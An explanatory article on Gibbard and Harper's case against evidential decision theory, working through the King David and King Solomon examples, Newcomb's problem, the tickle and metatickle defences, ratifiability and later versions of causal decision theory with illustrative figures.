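# Solomon's problem: Gibbard and Harper's case against evidential decision theory

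## King David: a choice on which both theories agree

Decision theory is the study of how a person ought to choose, given his beliefs and desires. Most decision theorists accept that he should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is roughly the act with the best outcome on average. Since the 1970s they have disagreed about how to calculate that average when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose expected effects are best, ignoring what the act merely indicates. In ordinary life the two rules nearly always lead to the same choice, since an act is usually good news only because of its effects.

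Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out the difference in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), one of the founding papers of CDT. In one of their examples, King David wants Bathsheba, another man's wife, and fears that summoning her would provoke a revolt. In another, King Solomon has a similar wish, but sending for the woman would be a sign of revolt without causing it. Nobody disputes what David should do, so his case is a good place to see how the two kinds of expected utility work.

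### David's options

Suppose David values the throne at 100, Bathsheba at 10, and having both at 110. (These values and the probabilities used later are illustrative.) He can send for her or abstain, and there may or may not be a revolt. For simplicity, we assume that he loses the throne if there is one.

| | Revolt | No revolt |
|---|---|---|
| David sends for Bathsheba | 10 | 110 |
| David abstains | 0 | 100 |

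Sending for Bathsheba seems better when we compare the two acts one column of the table at a time. David does better with her than without her, whether or not there is a revolt. In decision theory, one act dominates another when it is better in every state of the world, so here sending dominates abstaining.

This is bad advice for David. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who makes the same mistake. The student reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, and that studying would be wasted effort in both cases, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. David likewise overlooks that sending for Bathsheba makes a revolt more likely, so the column he ends up in depends partly on the row he picks.

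The standard fix is to use expected utility. To find the expected utility of sending, David multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability if he sends, and adds the products. He does the same for abstaining and compares the totals. By the same method, the student should study if studying raises his chance of passing enough to outweigh the effort.

### Two meanings of "if"

The phrase "its probability if he sends" has two possible meanings, and they lead to different theories.

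One is conditional probability, a standard concept in probability theory. The probability of an outcome O conditional on an act A, written P(O | A), is the probability of A and O together divided by the probability of A. In other words, it is the share of the possibilities containing the act that also contain the outcome. Conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin of unknown bias that lands heads. This is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, although the first toss has no influence on the second.

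The other meaning uses a counterfactual, a statement of the form "if I were to do A, then O would happen", which Gibbard and Harper wrote as A □→ O. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that such a statement is true when O holds in the nearest possible world where A holds, meaning the one most like the actual world apart from A and whatever goes with it. An agent may be unsure which counterfactuals are true, in which case he assigns them probabilities, as he would any other claim.

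Harper (2022), in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, borrows two sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams that show how much the two meanings can differ. Anyone who knows that Kennedy was shot dead will grant that if Oswald didn't shoot him, someone else did. Far fewer people believe that if Oswald hadn't shot him, someone else would have, since that would require something like a second gunman in waiting. We judge the first sentence by conditional probability, supposing that Oswald didn't do it, keeping the rest of the evidence, and seeing what follows. To judge the second, we need a view about what was causing what in Dallas.

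Gibbard and Harper defined one quantity for each meaning:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × D(O)

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × D(O)

Each sum runs over all possible outcomes. An outcome is a description specific enough to settle everything the agent cares about, and D(O) is the desirability of outcome O. The two formulas differ only in their probabilities. V is the news value of the act, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that one was going to do A. U is the act's causal expected utility, which measures how well it can be expected to serve the agent's ends. EDT is the rule to maximize V, and CDT is the rule to maximize U. Gibbard and Harper argued that U is the genuine expected utility.

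The formula for U assumes that for each act there is always a fact about which outcome it would have had, and not everyone accepts this. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow shows what goes wrong without the assumption. Suppose someone offers you a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both untrue and both get probability zero. U for the bet is therefore zero, the same as for turning it down, even though taking it would lose you at least $99. Later causal theorists built versions that assume less. David Lewis's, for example, needs only a fact about what the *chances* would be. Gallow also proves that the later formulas agree with the original wherever its assumption holds, given some further conditions that are harmless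 here. We can grant the assumption in David's story because, although he is unsure how his subjects would respond, there is something they would do.

### The figures for David

Let the probability of a revolt be 0.58 if David sends for Bathsheba and 0.22 if he abstains. Read as conditional probabilities, these figures give the news value of each act:

V(send) = 0.42 × 110 + 0.58 × 10 = 52

V(abstain) = 0.78 × 100 + 0.22 × 0 = 78

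Learning that he was going to abstain would be much the better news, so under EDT David should leave Bathsheba alone.

To calculate U, he has to ask what his subjects would do in response to each act. He could, for example, give probability 0.22 to a kingdom that would revolt whatever he did, 0.42 to one that would not revolt whatever he did, and 0.36 to one that would revolt only if he sent for Bathsheba. A kingdom that would revolt only if he abstained is implausible enough to ignore. The probability that there would be a revolt if he sent for her is then 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58, and the probability that there would be one if he abstained is 0.22. These are the same probabilities as before, so the results are the same too: U(send) is 52 and U(abstain) is 78. CDT and EDT both require him to abstain.

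The three kingdoms also explain the gap of 26. Sending gains David 10 in all of them, but in the touchy kingdom he also loses the throne, an expected loss of 0.36 × 100 = 36. Subtracting the gain of 10 leaves 26. Either rule would favour sending only if Bathsheba were worth more than 36 to him. The argument from dominance also no longer works if the columns of the table are the three kingdoms, which David's act does not alter. Sending is better by 10 in the discontented and loyal kingdoms but worse by 90 in the touchy one.

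It is no accident that V and U coincide here. The reason takes two steps:

P(A □→ O) = P(A □→ O | A) = P(O | A)

The second step holds very generally. In the possibilities where David does send, the statement "if he were to send, there would be a revolt" is true exactly when there is a revolt, because no possible world is nearer to the actual world than the actual world itself. In *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma*, Fusco (2022) traces this result to the third section of the 1978 paper.

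The first step depends on the details of the story. It holds if David's act is no evidence about which counterfactuals are true, which here means that sending for Bathsheba would give him no evidence about which kingdom he rules. That seems a fair assumption, since David's desire for Bathsheba is unrelated to his subjects' tempers, and his act bears on the revolt only by provoking it. If lustful kings tended to rule discontented kingdoms, the first step would fail, and V and U could differ.

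### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem was the first example in which the two quantities, U and V, rank the acts differently. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. He may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast his choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that he would take that box alone. The agent knows all this. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always find the million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, for example, V is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. The argument for taking both is that the agent cannot now change whether the million is there, and in either case both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one. The calculation of U agrees with this second argument, because the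 agent must use the same probability that the million is there for both acts, which makes U $1,000 higher for taking both. One-boxers reply that they are the ones who end up rich. Causal theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer, however rich, would have had another $1,000 by taking both.

### How the paper came about

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969, in a volume of essays honouring Carl Hempel. Nozick presented it as a conflict between two principles that both looked sound, dominance and the maximization of expected utility. The expected utility was V, the version Richard Jeffrey developed in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

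Stalnaker proposed a way to keep both principles in a letter to Lewis of May 21, 1972, later published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. Lewis had recently proved that the probability of a conditional cannot in general equal the corresponding conditional probability. If the two always matched, the two kinds of expected utility, V and U, could never differ. Stalnaker suggested that probabilities of conditionals were the right ones for deliberation. An act may be evidence for some desirable state without contributing to it, he wrote, but "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to do it. He had just come across Nozick's article and thought that the only rational choice was to take both boxes. With his definition of expected utility, he noted, the two principles no longer clash. He was quite ready to accept that someone who has taken both boxes should then bet against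 finding the million. Taking one box would have changed the fair odds on that bet but not the contents of the box.

Stalnaker also saw that an act can have both a causal link and a merely evidential link to an outcome, and that the two may reinforce each other or cancel out. Given the supposition above, David's case has only the causal link.

Gibbard and Harper took up the idea three years later. In the spring of 1975 the University of Western Ontario held a workshop on decision theory, and Gibbard was one of several guests staying at Harper's house. As Harper tells it, he brought up Lewis's proof and Stalnaker's response at a talk by Jeffrey, and the game theorist Anatol Rapoport offered to rearrange the programme to fit in a session on them. Harper went home and told Gibbard, and after a long discussion they had a draft for a joint presentation. Harper adds that Gibbard "deserves far more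 of the credit for that paper than I do".

That August they gave a much shorter version at the Fifth International Congress of Logic, Methodology and Philosophy of Science, also in London, Ontario. The following January, Gibbard and Harper (1976) circulated a full draft as a discussion paper of Northwestern University's Center for Mathematical Studies in Economics and Management Science. The finished paper appeared in the proceedings of the workshop, *Foundations and Applications of Decision Theory* (Hooker, Leach and McClennen 1978).

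Two anthologies later reprinted the paper. In *Ifs* (1981), which Harper edited with Stalnaker and Glenn Pearce, it comes directly after Stalnaker's two-page letter. It also opens the part on causal decision theory in *Decision, Probability and Utility* (Cambridge University Press, 1988).

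## King Solomon: a choice on which they disagree

King Solomon also wants another man's wife and fears losing his throne, but he has read some psychology and political science. In Gibbard and Harper's story, his reading has taught him four things:

1. Every king is either charismatic or uncharismatic. His type depends on his genes and early childhood, and nothing he does as an adult can change it.
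2. Charismatic kings tend to act justly, and uncharismatic kings unjustly.
3. Successful revolts against charismatic kings are rare, while those against uncharismatic kings are frequent.
4. Unjust acts do not cause successful revolts. Uncharismatic kings lose their thrones because of their "sneaky, ignoble bearing", which they have however they behave.

Solomon knows that sending for another man's wife is unjust, but not which type of king he is. (Some later accounts tell this story about David, which runs together two cases that point in opposite directions.)

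Charisma is a common cause here, meaning a factor that produces both an act and an outcome, so that the two are correlated though neither causes the other. A king who lacks it is more likely to send for the woman and, separately, more likely to face a revolt. Sending would therefore be a bad sign for Solomon, but it would do him no harm. The case is now a stock objection to EDT under the name "Solomon's problem", as in the online post *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon’s Problem?*

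### The figures for Solomon

Suppose Solomon, like David, values the throne at 100 and the woman at 10. The probability of a revolt is 0.7 if he is uncharismatic and 0.1 if he is charismatic, whether or not he sends for the woman. Charisma therefore screens off the act from the revolt, which means that once we know a king's type, his act gives no further evidence about whether he will face a revolt. An uncharismatic king who sends for the woman can expect 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 10 = 40, and the other three figures follow in the same way.

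| | Uncharismatic | Charismatic |
|---|---|---|
| Solomon sends for the woman | 40 | 100 |
| Solomon abstains | 30 | 90 |

To get from this table to an expected utility, Solomon needs a probability for each column. At the moment he thinks the two types equally likely. If he learned that he was going to send, he would raise the probability that he is uncharismatic to 0.8, and if he learned that he was going to abstain, he would lower it to 0.2. V uses these conditional probabilities:

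V(send) = 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52

V(abstain) = 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 90 = 78

U uses the same probabilities for both acts, because Solomon's type would be the same whichever he chose:

U(send) = 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 70

U(abstain) = 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 90 = 60

EDT therefore requires Solomon to abstain, and CDT requires him to send for the woman. The CDT result does not depend on how likely he thinks it is that he is charismatic. If he were 90 per cent sure that he was uncharismatic, U would be 46 for sending and 36 for abstaining, and the gap would still be 10, the value he places on having her.

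The news values are the same as David's. The probability of a revolt is again 0.58 conditional on sending and 0.22 conditional on abstaining, and V depends only on these probabilities and the desirability of the outcomes. V is therefore the same whether sending would provoke a revolt or would only be a sign of one. Anyone who thinks that David should abstain and Solomon should send must base that judgment on something besides V.

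### Why V and U come apart

Gibbard and Harper proved that V and U are equal whenever the act is probabilistically independent of the relevant counterfactuals, as David's was. Fusco explains in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that the proof needs two assumptions about counterfactuals. The first, modus ponens, is that if A happens, and S would happen if A did, then S happens. The second, conditional excluded middle, is that either S would happen if A did, or S would not happen if A did.

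Suppose the agent does A. If A □→ S is true, then S happens, by modus ponens. If A □→ S is false, then A □→ not-S is true, by conditional excluded middle, so S doesn't happen. Given A, then, A □→ S is true exactly when S happens, so P(A □→ S | A) = P(S | A), the equation we used for David.

Solomon's act, however, is not independent of the counterfactuals. David had to allow for a touchy kingdom, which would revolt only if he sent for Bathsheba, but Solomon knows that his act would make no difference to whether his subjects revolt. There is a 0.4 probability that they would revolt whatever he did, and a 0.6 probability that they would not revolt in either case. "If I were to send for her, there would be a revolt" therefore has a probability of 0.4. If he learned that he was going to send for her, he would raise this to 0.58, because he would then think it more likely that he was uncharismatic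 and that his subjects were going to revolt anyway. CDT uses 0.4 to evaluate sending for her, while EDT uses 0.58.

The second figure takes account of more evidence, which might seem a reason for Solomon to use it too. The philosopher Andy Egan argued for something like this in 2007. He proposed that an agent weighing an act should use the probabilities he would give to the counterfactuals if he learned that he had done it. Egan wanted a theory that still recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But as Fusco points out, given the two assumptions above, his proposal turns U back into V. Solomon would value sending at 52 and abstaining at 78, so he would abstain.

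This comparison is flawed because it judges each act using a different probability of revolt. If Solomon decides to send and comes to believe that a revolt has probability 0.58, he expects 52 from sending, but at that same probability he would expect only 42 from abstaining. If he decides to abstain instead, he expects 78, but would expect 88 from sending. So deciding to abstain gives him good news and also a reason to change his mind.

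### The argument from dominance

In the table above, sending is better by 10 in both columns, so it dominates abstaining. This is why Solomon's opinion of himself made no difference to CDT's verdict.

The same style of argument would have led David to a bad choice when the columns were "revolt" and "no revolt". Gibbard and Harper therefore trust it only when the states are causally independent of the choice. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives their definition, on which a state S is causally independent of the choice between A and B when (A □→ S) ↔ (B □→ S). In words, S would hold either under both acts or under neither. Each state then has the same probability in the calculation of U for both acts, so an act that is better in every state must have the higher U.

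David's revolt fails this test, because in the touchy kingdom there would be a revolt if he sent for Bathsheba and none if he abstained. Solomon's charisma passes it. Evidentialists instead require the states to be *probabilistically* independent of the acts. Charisma fails that requirement, since its probability changes with what Solomon does.

We can now set out the argument against EDT:

1. EDT requires Solomon to abstain.
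2. Whichever type of king he is, Solomon would do better to send, and his choice makes no difference to his type.
3. If an agent knows that one act would be better than another in every state, and that his choice makes no difference to the state, it is irrational for him to choose the worse act.
4. So it would be irrational for Solomon to abstain.
5. So EDT requires an irrational choice.

The first premise follows from the figures, although some evidentialists reply that Solomon would already have noticed his desire for the woman and would learn nothing more from his act. The second premise is part of the story. Someone who accepts both must reject the third to defend EDT.

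Lewis (1981) objected in *Causal Decision Theory* that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which the agent tries to get good news about things he can't control. By abstaining, Solomon would give up the woman to get the good news that he is probably charismatic. He could give up much more than 10 for this news, since on these figures EDT tells him to abstain unless he values her at more than 36. The extra safety of David's throne is worth 36 to David, but Solomon could give up as much as that without being any safer.

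A causal theorist can still take account of some kinds of news. An act can be evidence about how good things already are, or about whether the act itself would make them better or worse. In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* (2020), Gallow proposes a theory that takes account of the second kind and ignores the first. Solomon's case involves only the first kind, because he already knows that sending would leave him better off by exactly 10.

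An evidentialist can reply that kings who abstain do better. If many kings have faced this choice, with frequencies that match Solomon's probabilities, those who abstained averaged 78 and those who sent averaged 52. But this is because four-fifths of those who abstained were charismatic, compared with a fifth of those who sent. Among charismatic kings, those who sent averaged 100 and those who abstained averaged 90. Among uncharismatic kings, the averages were 40 and 30. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and they would not conclude from the overall averages that abstaining is good for kings. The evidentialist may insist that Solomon can apply only the overall averages to himself, because he doesn't know which group he belongs to. That is true, but he does know that he belongs to one of the two groups, and that sending would be better for him in either.

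### The comparison with Newcomb's problem

Gibbard and Harper held that Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Sending for the woman corresponds to taking both boxes, the woman to the $1,000 that the agent can be sure of, and the throne to the million. Solomon's charisma, like the predictor's forecast, is settled before the agent chooses, and the choice is evidence about it.

The comparison helps Gibbard and Harper because Newcomb's problem is so strange. Few people have firm views about how to deal with a nearly infallible predictor, and someone who takes one box may half suspect that the choice somehow affects what is inside. Solomon's case needs only a personality trait and a correlation, and nobody is likely to think that he could become charismatic by not sending for another man's wife. The example sets aside the injustice of sending for her. If we agree that he should send for her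 on those terms, and the two cases are alike, we should also agree that taking both boxes is the rational choice in Newcomb's problem.

Solomon's case also makes it harder to dismiss the disagreement as science fiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essential feature of Newcomb's problem is that an inferior act is correlated with a good state that it does nothing to bring about. The predictor is one way to produce such a correlation. Philosophers usually illustrate the point with medical Newcomb problems, in which an attractive act is a symptom, but not a cause, of a bad condition. Fusco's example is seeing a therapist, which is evidence that a person suffers from anxiety. It would be odd to avoid therapy for that reason, since therapy doesn't make anyone anxious.

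Gibbard and Harper found the same structure in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but each can take his own cooperation as a sign that the other will cooperate.

A convinced one-boxer could accept the analogy and conclude instead that Solomon should abstain. He could also deny that the cases are alike, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later did.

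### Objections to the use of counterfactuals

Daniel Hunter and Reed Richter attacked the method itself in 1978. They disputed Gibbard and Harper's claims about the truth and probability of the counterfactuals in Newcomb's problem, and argued that if those claims were wrong, calculating U did not adequately represent rational choice.

Such claims are open to dispute. Gibbard and Harper needed the million to be equally likely to be in the opaque box whichever act the agent were to perform. But with a very reliable predictor, it is also natural to say that if the agent were to take both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and the opaque box would be empty. Philosophers call such a counterfactual "backtracking" because it goes from a supposed act back to what must have happened earlier.

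Dorst suggests that a reliable predictor must be right in nearby possible worlds as well as in the actual one, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to be so confident in the prediction. So the million is there in the nearest world where the agent takes one box, but not in the nearest world where he takes both. If the predictor is right in every nearby world, and the million is worth 100 and the thousand 10, then U is 100 for one box and 10 for both. Gibbard and Harper designed their theory to support two-boxing, but here it recommends taking one box.

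Dorst concludes that counterfactuals are a poor guide to causes. He imagines someone deciding whether to go to the zoo today, on what would be his only trip there ever. It would have been true a year ago that he was one year away from going to the zoo if he were to go today, but not if he were to stay at home. By Gibbard and Harper's definition, this fact about last year is not causally independent of today's choice, yet today's choice surely cannot have caused anything last year.

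Solomon's case is open to the same objection. Someone might say that if Solomon were to send for the woman, it would be because he lacked charisma, and so there would probably be a revolt. If we read all the counterfactuals in the formula this way, U would move towards V, and abstaining might become the rational choice under CDT. This reading is less tempting here than in Newcomb's problem, because charismatic kings do sometimes act unjustly, so we can imagine a charismatic Solomon sending for her without departing far from the actual world. Still, a theory of rational choice should not depend on which reading of a sentence sounds natural.

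One answer is to stipulate that, when we calculate U, we rule out backtracking readings and hold fixed whatever the act doesn't influence. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper on the other side of the debate about Newcomb's problem, accepts that Gibbard and Harper may do this, but also shows that backtracking is sometimes good English. If a man is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, we can truly say that if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight.

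### The same verdict from Skyrms and Lewis

The other answer is to leave the counterfactuals out of the formula. The philosopher Brian Skyrms did this in 1980 by dividing the facts into those the agent cannot influence, K, and those he may be able to influence, C. The expected utility of an act is then

Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K and A) × D(C and K and A)]

The inner sum runs over the facts the agent may influence and gives the value of the act given one setting of the facts he cannot influence. The outer sum averages these values, using the same weights for every act. For Solomon, K is his charisma and C is whether there is a revolt. The inner sums are the four numbers in the table above, so sending comes to 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 70 and abstaining to 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 90 = 60. If we take David's three possible kingdoms as K, the same formula gives 52 for sending and 78 for abstaining. The formula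 therefore ranks sending higher for Solomon and abstaining higher for David, whereas V could not distinguish the two cases.

Lewis's version uses dependency hypotheses, his term for complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what he does now. The expected utility of an act is Σ P(K) × D(K and A), where K now ranges over these hypotheses. Solomon has two to consider, and on both the chance of a revolt is the same whatever he does. Either he is uncharismatic and the chance is 0.7, or he is charismatic and it is 0.1. These hypotheses correspond to the columns of the table, so the results are again 70 and 60.

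Lewis and Skyrms both made use of counterfactuals, although neither's formula contains the probability of one. As Gallow shows, Lewis went on to identify dependency hypotheses with sets of counterfactuals about what the chances would be if the agent did one thing or another. Skyrms was more wary, because he thought ordinary counterfactuals ambiguous. He started from the factors outside the agent's influence and defined the counterfactuals he needed in terms of them. His definition holds Solomon's charisma fixed in "if Solomon were to send", which rules out the backtracking reading. With counterfactuals defined this way, Skyrms was happy to accept Gibbard and Harper's formula as well.

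The philosopher Brad Armendt counted these as three of the four versions of CDT, along with Howard Sobel's. He judged the four very similar in spirit, though with philosophically significant differences. To apply Skyrms's or Lewis's version, an agent needs a view about what he can and cannot influence. Such a view may be hard to get in real life, but Solomon has it from his books.

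## A Solomon who knows his own desires

The case against EDT assumes that sending for the woman would give Solomon bad news about himself. The main reply on behalf of EDT is that he already has this news. A king deciding whether to send for another man's wife can tell how much he wants her. If uncharismatic kings send for such women because they want them more, Solomon's desire is already evidence that he is uncharismatic, and he learns nothing more by acting on it.

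Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with a person facing Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in the left little finger only when the million is in the opaque box. Someone who knows whether he has the tickle knows whether the million is there, so his choice of boxes gives him no further evidence about it. Solomon's desire is a less reliable sign than this tickle, but his knowledge of it can likewise make his choice uninformative.

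### The figures with the desire included

Suppose we change the story so that charisma affects what a king does only by affecting how much he wants to do it. Solomon notices a strong desire for the woman, and he knows that four-fifths of kings with such a desire are uncharismatic. He therefore puts the probability that he is uncharismatic at 0.8 before he has done anything. His act will not change this figure, because among kings who feel as he does, those who send are no more likely to be uncharismatic than those who abstain. In other words, the desire screens off the act from charisma. The news values become:

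V(send) = 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52

V(abstain) = 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42

The news value of sending is still 52, but that of abstaining has fallen from 78 to 42, because abstaining is no longer evidence that he is charismatic. EDT now recommends sending. U is also 52 for sending and 42 for abstaining, because CDT uses Solomon's new opinion of himself too.

EDT can recommend sending for the woman even if the desire does not screen off the act completely. An uncharismatic king can expect 60 less than a charismatic one whatever he does, and the woman is worth 10. EDT therefore recommends abstaining only if the probability that Solomon is uncharismatic is more than 10/60, or one sixth, higher given sending than given abstaining. In the original case the difference was 0.6. Suppose Solomon can judge the strength of his desire only roughly, so that abstaining would still lower the probability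 from 0.8 to 0.7. V is then 48 for abstaining, and EDT still recommends sending. If abstaining would lower the probability to 0.6, V is 54 for abstaining, and EDT recommends that instead.

### Eells's metatickles

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this idea into a general defence of EDT in the early 1980s. People do not always feel a telltale desire, but Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a "metatickle", which is a proposition describing his own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in a few lines of probability. With T for the metatickle, it applies to Solomon as follows:

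1. A lack of charisma can lead a rational king to send only by giving him beliefs and desires that make sending the best choice by his own lights.
2. So, given his beliefs and desires, his charisma makes no further difference to whether he sends: P(send | T and uncharismatic) = P(send | T and charismatic).
3. Probabilistic independence holds in both directions, so sending makes no further difference to the probability that he is uncharismatic: P(uncharismatic | T and send) = P(uncharismatic | T and abstain).
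4. Solomon knows T, so V uses the same probability for both acts, and sending comes out ahead by 10.

Solomon may have to discover T as he deliberates. Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes the process Eells had in mind. The agent calculates the news value of each act and leans towards the act with the higher value. He treats this leaning as new evidence about himself, calculates again, and continues until nothing changes. A Solomon who has not yet noticed his desire starts with news values of 78 for abstaining and 52 for sending, so he leans towards abstaining. But a king who leans that way is probably charismatic, and the surer Solomon becomes that he will abstain, the less he would learn by doing it, so sending eventually looks better.

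Eells expected deliberation to end with the choice that CDT recommends. Skyrms showed in 1982 that it can stop before it gets there. In his model, the act is strong evidence while the agent is undecided, but the evidence fades to nothing as he becomes certain of what he will do. Let x be the probability that Solomon gives to sending, and let the difference that his act makes to the probability of being uncharismatic be 2.4x(1 − x). When x is one half, the difference is 0.6 and EDT favours abstaining, so x falls. When x reaches about 0.075, the difference is one sixth, the two news values are equal, and he has no reason to move either way. If x fell any lower, sending would look better and x would rise again. He ends up almost sure that he will abstain, but never certain. He becomes certain of sending only if he starts out more than 92.5 per cent sure of it.

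Eells replied that an agent under pressure to decide would not stay stuck. Huttegger objects that this pressure is not part of the agent's beliefs or preferences about the outcomes, so the reply amounts to a new decision theory. He asks instead why a rational agent should stop thinking just because two acts look equally good, when the agent still regards his choice as evidence about something he cares about. In Huttegger's model, the agent keeps learning about his own attitudes, and his act provides less and less evidence even when the news values are tied. Once the difference drops below one sixth, Solomon leans towards sending and eventually becomes certain that he will.

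Khan tested this model on another of Gibbard and Harper's cases, Death in Damascus. Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and she believes that Death has reliably predicted where she will be and will meet her there. Whichever city she leans towards, the other looks safer. Survival adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing subtracts 1. A causal theorist who takes account of her own leanings ends up undecided, with a 0.474 probability of fleeing. If Death is equally reliable in both cities, an evidential theorist in Huttegger's model whose two conditional probabilities meet halfway becomes certain that she will stay. She ends up at 0.474 only if the conditional probabilities take a less direct route and happen to meet when her probability of fleeing is 0.474. Khan concludes that a full reconciliation of EDT and CDT needs further, questionable assumptions. Solomon's case needs none of them,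 because Khan agrees that the route makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, and sending dominates abstaining just as taking both boxes dominates taking one.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, had already proved that no coherent and continuous model of deliberation makes V and U agree at the end of every decision. In his example, a "nice demon" who never errs rewards people for doing what he predicted, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. V stays at 1 for the first act and 2 for the second throughout deliberation. But an agent who has settled on the first act is sure that the demon predicted it, so U is 1 for that act and 0 for the other.

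### Jeffrey's ratifiability test

Jeffrey came to think that his theory gave the wrong answer in these cases, and he proposed changing the rule so that an agent should choose a ratifiable act. An act is ratifiable if it is still at least as good as any other, supposing the agent has finally decided on it. Jeffrey summed this up as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." If Solomon's act provides no evidence beyond what his decision already provides, only sending is ratifiable, because if he had decided to abstain, he would still expect to gain 10 by sending instead.

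Jeffrey wanted a rule that did not refer to causes. Skyrms argues that nobody can define ratifiability precisely without first separating the agent's acts from the states he cannot influence, and that this separation is itself a causal judgment.

Jeffrey tried to manage without it by distinguishing the decision from the act, since a person might decide on one act and perform another. Suppose uncharismatic kings are prone to such slips. If Solomon decided to abstain, he would put the probability that he is uncharismatic at 0.2, but he would raise it if he learned that he had sent for the woman after all. If it rose above about 0.37, abstaining would pass the test. Jeffrey credited a similar case, involving two prisoners, to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, and by 1983 he no longer thought that ratifiability solved every problem. Sobel finds such slips hard to imagine, because Jeffrey did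 not count a change of mind as a slip, so the king would have to send for the woman without having reversed his decision.

Slips are a problem for Eells too, because his argument shows only that Solomon's decision is no further evidence about his charisma. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that Eells must also assume that slips are equally likely in either direction, given the agent's beliefs, desires and circumstances. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, had already replied in 1986 that an agent who expects his act to follow the correlation however he deliberates should not regard his problem as one for decision theory. Armendt answers that a bias in someone's slips can be large enough to make EDT give the wrong advice while still leaving the outcome largely up to him. That seems right, since a king who carries out nine-tenths of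 his decisions still has good reason to deliberate.

### Sobel's popcorn

Sobel's main objection concerns cases in which neither act dominates. Someone in a cinema badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure it has sold out. He believes that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too briefly to notice consciously, whenever there is some left, and that he will go to the lobby only if this signal influences him. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn, so it has a higher V than staying. CDT recommends staying, because he is nearly sure there is none. Further deliberation makes matters worse for EDT, because the calculation inclines him to go, he takes this inclination as a sign of popcorn, and going has an even greater advantage in V when he recalculates.

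Eells replied in *The Popcorn Problem* (1989) that this was not a genuine counterexample. One may doubt whether an inclination that a man can trace to his own calculations is evidence of a hidden signal. In any case, Sobel grants that Eells's conclusion follows when the rational act is dominant, as it is for Solomon. The popcorn case threatens the claim that EDT, properly applied, is always right.

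In *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988), Sobel added that even ideal followers of the two theories would hope for different things in some cases where someone else acts. A courtier who doesn't know Solomon's desires, for instance, lacks the evidence of the tickle. He would be glad to hear that the king had abstained, because abstaining is a sign of charisma, although he should advise the king to send for the woman.

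### How well Solomon must know himself

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also give good advice to people who are only partly rational. Such a person may be unable to tell how strong his desires are until he acts, or something besides his beliefs and desires may influence his choice.

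Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since an agent needs probabilities for hypotheses about what causes what. He also argues that nobody can be guided by a decision theory without access to the beliefs and desires it takes as inputs. A commenter on *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon’s Problem?* made a similar point. If God promised Solomon that he would keep his throne, Solomon would do as he liked, so he must have some way of knowing what he likes.

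These replies show that Solomon can know he values the woman at 10 and the throne at 100, which he needs to know under either theory. The tickle defence also requires this knowledge to be evidence about his charisma. If kings of both types valued the woman at 10, knowing that he does too would give him no such evidence, and the correlation between charisma and sending for her would have to come from something else.

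### Charisma that affects how a king reasons

Another commenter on the same post suggested such a way. Perhaps charismatic kings feel the same temptation but eventually find a reason to resist it, while uncharismatic kings worry about their thrones but find a reason to think that sending is safe. The tickle defence is such a reason, so a Solomon who uses it to talk himself into sending has behaved like an uncharismatic king and should take this as a bad sign. If the original correlation holds for kings who reason as he does, the news values return to 52 for sending and 78 for abstaining.

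A later comment replied that an ideally rational agent could not have a trait that bends his reasoning in this way. Eells had argued similarly in 1982 that a common cause can affect a rational person's beliefs and desires, but not which decision rule he uses. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, gave a different argument in 2014. In his case, a lesion causes both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Such a lesion would make people smoke even if they had never heard of the correlation. For people who haven't heard of it, EDT and CDT give the same advice, so the lesion cannot work by making people follow one theory rather than the other.

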